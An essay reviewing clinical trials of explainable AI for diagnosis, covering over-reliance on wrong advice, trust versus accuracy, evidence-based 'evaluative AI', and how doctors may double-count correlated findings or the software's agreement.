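Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time on her own, and an explanation makes her follow the software in an additional 10% of cases. Her accuracy rises by 3 percentage points if the software is always right, but falls by 1.3 points if it is right 57% of the time. The explanation persuades her equally either way, so a trial with only correct advice can't distinguish an explanation that helps doctors judge the advice from one that merely persuades them to follow it.

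*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 222 physicians. The physicians received a correct diagnosis with each chest X-ray, and some X-rays also had a mark showing where the problem was. The marks raised the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.7 points (p = 0.042). Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant (p = 0.12).

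The effect may well be the same for both groups, though the title presents it as a benefit for non-specialists. The two figures, 5.7 and 3.4, are close, and the fact that only one is statistically significant is not evidence that the groups differ. The effect is plausible because a mark saves the reader from searching the image, but it is unknown how the physicians would have treated a mark in the wrong place.

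The control condition can matter as much as the AI advice. In Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 clinicians judged from a photograph and a short history whether patients had strep throat. For the first four cases they had the Centor score, a standard measure based on age, fever, cough and two physical signs. For the next four they had a mock AI's diagnosis, which was always correct, with one of three explanations: the AI's accuracy figures, a bar chart of four features, or similar photographs.

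Sensitivity was 10% with the Centor score and 60 to 62% with the AI. For patients with strep throat, the Centor display showed an 11 to 17% probability of strep, which a clinician reading it correctly would take as "no strep", while the AI display printed "positive". The trial therefore compared a low probability with a correct answer. No group received the AI's verdict alone, so the trial can't show what the explanations added.

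The study can compare the three explanations. Sensitivity was about equal across them, but specificity was 90% with similar photographs and 65% with the bar chart of contributions. Clinicians who saw the chart were therefore more likely to diagnose strep in healthy patients whom the AI had correctly cleared. Each clinician saw only two such patients, so this evidence is weak, but it doesn't support the idea that such a chart is the natural way to explain a diagnosis.

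In other trials too, the measured benefit of an explanation depends on what it is compared with. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians scored 4.4 points higher with the ordinary model and its heat maps than they did unaided, but only 1.5 points higher than they did with the same model without heat maps. The 1.5-point difference measures the effect of the explanation itself.

### Advice that is often wrong

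Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a poor AI system in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. It had done well in the laboratory but was right for only 12 of the study's 21 sets of arm and hand X-rays. The 94 participants were qualified or student radiographers, who take X-rays and in some countries also interpret them. Each participant judged three examinations, first without the AI, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence.

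| | Alone | After the heat map | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heat map didn't help when the AI was right. On examinations that showed an injury or disease, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heat map, then rose to 72% after the verdict. The map may have drawn participants' attention away from the fracture. But nobody looked at the images a second time without a map, so some of the fall could also be due to participants changing their minds on a second look. Viewing conditions were also poor, with 43% of participants reading the X-rays on a mobile phone.

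Students changed their minds after seeing a heat map in 23.5% of cases, and qualified radiographers did so in 14.3%. When the AI was wrong, its feedback as a whole lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among the students and 4.3 points among the qualified radiographers. This fits the common view that people with less expertise are easier to mislead.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. Explanations written by a language model made laypeople more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, while the physicians coped better with its errors (university report by MIT IMES, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). Digital Health Insights (2026), a trade publication, concludes that adding an explanation might do more harm than good in some situations.

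Expertise does not fully protect clinicians, however. Those in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues treat such patients for a living, but the biased model still misled them.

### Trust without accuracy, and the reverse

Explanations can raise trust without improving diagnoses. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that names the features suggesting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and marks them on the image. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its explanation too. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) went from 66% to 72% to 73%. The explanation's gain of about one point was not significant, but the explanation significantly increased the clinicians' trust in the system and their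 confidence in their own diagnoses.

Making clinicians more confident without making them more accurate may not help patients. A wrongly confident clinician may skip precautions that an unsure one might take, such as removing the mole or asking a colleague.

The strep throat trial found the opposite mismatch. Clinicians agreed with the AI in 63 to 76% of cases and with the Centor score in only 42%, yet they rated the AI as less trustworthy when it came with the bar chart or the accuracy figures. They also acted on their doubts, ordering a confirmatory test for 51% of patients without strep throat when they had the bar chart and 30% when they had the Centor score. Extra in-person tests defeat part of the purpose of a remote screening tool, even if the diagnoses are better.

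The radiographers' trust also fell, from about 4 to 3.3 on a scale of 0 to 5, although their accuracy rose overall. The system was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, so lower trust was the right response. Higher trust therefore isn't always better, and a trust questionnaire can't replace a count of right and wrong decisions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize studies that collect overall trust ratings without considering how well the system performs. Their experiment on skin lesions, with 418 laypeople, separates what people are told to expect of the system from what they experience over 15 cases.

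### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

If people rely too heavily on software's recommendations, the software could stop giving them. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes this approach and calls it "evaluative AI". The doctor chooses which diagnoses to consider, and the program shows the evidence for and against each one. The program may narrow down the options, but it doesn't pick one.

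Miller's argument starts from the premise that experts use intuition to find a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing attention on one option, and the usual explanation makes the problem worse because it gives only reasons for that option. A doctor who disagrees gets no help with her own idea. If the system gave evidence on every option without recommending one, she could test her idea and couldn't simply follow a recommendation.

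Miller limits the proposal to fairly high-stakes decisions that people make rarely and have time for, so it would suit a puzzling patient on a ward better than a trauma case. In support, he reports that when he described the two kinds of adviser at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred the one who gives recommendations. But preference is a poor guide here. In experiments Miller cites, requiring people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's answer slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked this approach least.

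*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea using weights of evidence. In the study, 302 laypeople judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weights behind it, a second saw those weights without the prediction, and a third saw the weights for all three price classes. By design, the model was wrong on six of the twelve houses.

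| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence people state and the outcome (1 if they are right, 0 if they are wrong), so lower is better. The third group did best and took no longer than the others. All three groups did worse than the 0.25 that anyone would score by always stating 50% confidence, but the houses were a hard set.

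The trade-off depends on how accurate the model is. Showing the evidence for all classes reduced wrong agreement by 20.6 points and increased wrong disagreement by 6.6. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the two effects would cancel out when the model was right in 20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6), or 76%, of cases. Above that, hiding the recommendation would cause more errors than it prevented. The 76% figure is only a rough guide, because people might trust a better model more. The true threshold may also be lower, since a person who rejects a wrong price class can still choose the other wrong one. But many diagnostic models are right more than 76% of the time, and a result from a model that is wrong half the time doesn't apply to them.

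Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. Laypeople estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. One group had no help, and three others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, or both. A fifth group had to click a button to see the evidence, as Miller proposes. Displaying evidence this way did not significantly improve the estimates, and people engaged with it only superficially. Kornowicz notes several differences from the house price study, including more features and a control group without AI. In a pretest, people had struggled to understand bar charts of evidence, so he added text.

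The list of five diagnoses in the radiology trial is another reason for caution, although it didn't test Miller's proposal. The list still contained a recommendation because it ranked the options, and it didn't set out the evidence against each one.

The house price study is also an unintended test of double counting. Le and colleagues calculated the weights with naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent within each price class. The six features include the quality of construction, the quality of the kitchen, the age of the house and central air conditioning. Well-built houses tend to have good kitchens, and new ones tend to have air conditioning, so the bars very likely count some of the same evidence more than once. The instructions told participants to give more attention to important features, but did not tell them to discount features that repeat one another.

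A second experiment, in which 95 other people explained their answers, suggests that some just counted the bars. One participant, undecided between a low and a medium price, reasoned that the amount of positive and negative evidence was the same for both. For another house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and every participant chose medium, but the true price was high. Le and colleagues call such evidence deceptive. Double counting can make careful readers too confident when overlapping bars agree, although it can't turn a negative bar positive.

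In a later, medical version of the study, participants used EvaSkan, a program described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024). The user uploads a magnified image of a skin lesion and selects a diagnosis, and the program displays the evidence for and against it. According to the study's supplement, *Domain 2*, participants first reported their experience in diagnosing skin cancer, with "no experience" as a possible answer. They then diagnosed lesions, alternating between this display and an ordinary recommendation, and answered interview questions. Interviews are useful for learning how people read a display, but much less so for measuring whether it improves their diagnoses.

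The supplement also lists the seven visual concepts that EvaSkan uses as evidence. Two of them have the same name, "irregular pigmentation", and a third is "dark irregular pigmentation". A reader could therefore see three bars for what may be nearly the same finding. The interviewers asked what participants thought of the quality of the evidence, but their prepared questions didn't include whether any of it was redundant. (The seventh concept is hair, which Le and colleagues give elsewhere as an example of evidence that a clinician should ignore.)

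### Whether readers correct for correlation

A list of overlapping findings would do little harm if doctors discounted the overlap themselves. Experiments outside medicine suggest that many people don't.

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number from the reports of four sources, each of which was right on average but imprecise. One group saw all four reports. The other saw the first report and three averages, each of the first report and one of the others. Participants knew how the averages were made, so both groups had the same information.

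If the first source reports 1,000 and the other three report 200 each, the best estimate from the reports is their mean, 400. The second group sees 1,000, 600, 600 and 600, where each 600 is the average of 1,000 and one of the other reports. Somebody who takes the mean of these four numbers gets 700, because all four include the first report. To avoid this, she has to work out from each 600 that the other source reported 200.

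Many participants didn't do this, and their estimates were too close to the first source's report. The bias varied widely, with some people ignoring the correlation almost completely and others handling it correctly. Most had the mathematical skill to get it right, and many did much better when the researchers drew their attention to the underlying independent reports.

Overlap between findings may also make people more confident. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) that people feel surer of a prediction when the evidence is consistent. Correlated findings agree more often than independent ones, so they more often produce this confidence, although together they contain less information. A doctor who sees raised white cells, raised C-reactive protein, fever and a fast pulse may be confident because the findings agree.

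These experiments are only indirect evidence about doctors. Medical training teaches that some tests measure the same thing, and few doctors would count jaundice and a high bilirubin level as two separate findings. But the participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment had all the information they needed to correct for the overlap, whereas a doctor who sees +6.0 beside each of two blood tests does not. She may suspect that the tests overlap, but she can't work out by how much from the separate weights.

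No published trial appears to have tested whether clinicians notice redundant items in a diagnostic explanation, or whether such items change their decisions. Several trials have shown clinicians explanations with overlapping items. For example, the bar chart for strep throat had separate bars for redness, pus and enlarged tonsils, which are all signs of an inflamed throat, but the researchers did not vary the overlap.

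Such a trial would be easy to run. One group of doctors could see a ledger for the patient with abdominal pain that lists her raised white cell count once, and another group could see the same ledger with the count repeated under another name. The second entry adds no information, so any increase in the doctors' estimates would be double counting. A third group could see the two blood tests on one line with their joint weight. Enke and Zimmermann's result gives some reason to expect this grouping to help, because it draws attention to what the findings share.

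### When the doctor and the software agree

Even with a perfect explanation, a doctor can count the same evidence twice by treating the software's answer as independent of her own. Suppose she sees the two raised blood tests, which multiply the odds of appendicitis by 6, and puts the probability at 60%. The software reads the same two results and also gives 60%. The probability is still 60%, because the software has added no new information about the patient. But its answer feels like a second opinion, and if she treated it as one, she would multiply her odds of 1.5 by 6 again and get 9, or 90%. The agreement shows only that neither of them has misread the results or miscalculated.

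Her conclusion should depend on which findings each of them has used. In this table, the blood tests have a joint ratio of 6, and migration of pain has a ratio of 3.

| Doctor has used | Software has used | Doctor's estimate | Software's estimate | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | Blood tests | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Migration of pain | Blood tests | 43% | 60% | 82% |
| Blood tests and migration | Blood tests | 82% | 60% | 82% |

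In the second row, the correct probability is higher than either estimate because each estimate is based on some evidence that the other leaves out. In the third row, the software uses no evidence that the doctor doesn't already have, so she should ignore its lower figure rather than take the average, 71%. No fixed rule for combining the two estimates works in all three rows.

This gives explanations a use that the trials haven't measured. The doctor can't tell which row applies from "60%" alone, but she can if the software also lists the findings it used, even without their weights. If it also gives the joint weight of the blood tests, she can add her own evidence on migration and get the correct answer.

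Doctor and software can also make the same errors for other reasons. Developers often train models on diagnoses that doctors made, so a model can learn their habits along with their knowledge. A model that relies on an existing order for a scan, like the one in the emergency department example, partly repeats a colleague's suspicion. If two estimates are equally good and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

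2 / (1 + r)

independent estimates. With no correlation, the doctor and the software are worth two opinions. With a correlation of 0.6 they are worth 1.25, and with a correlation of 1 they are worth one. The reports with shared errors in Shao and colleagues' experiment lost value in the same way.

Combining physicians' and models' diagnoses can still improve accuracy when their errors differ. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled physicians' diagnoses for more than 2,000 written cases with those of five language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models tended to fail on different cases. The physicians had made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers.

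Hospital doctors usually see the software's diagnosis before they have settled on their own, so their agreement may just copy it. Asking them to decide first would keep the two judgements more separate, and Le and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance on wrong advice. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors received them early and hardly helped once doctors had formed a view. A hospital that wants the software to influence its doctors may therefore have to show the suggestion early, and should then not count their agreement as confirmation.
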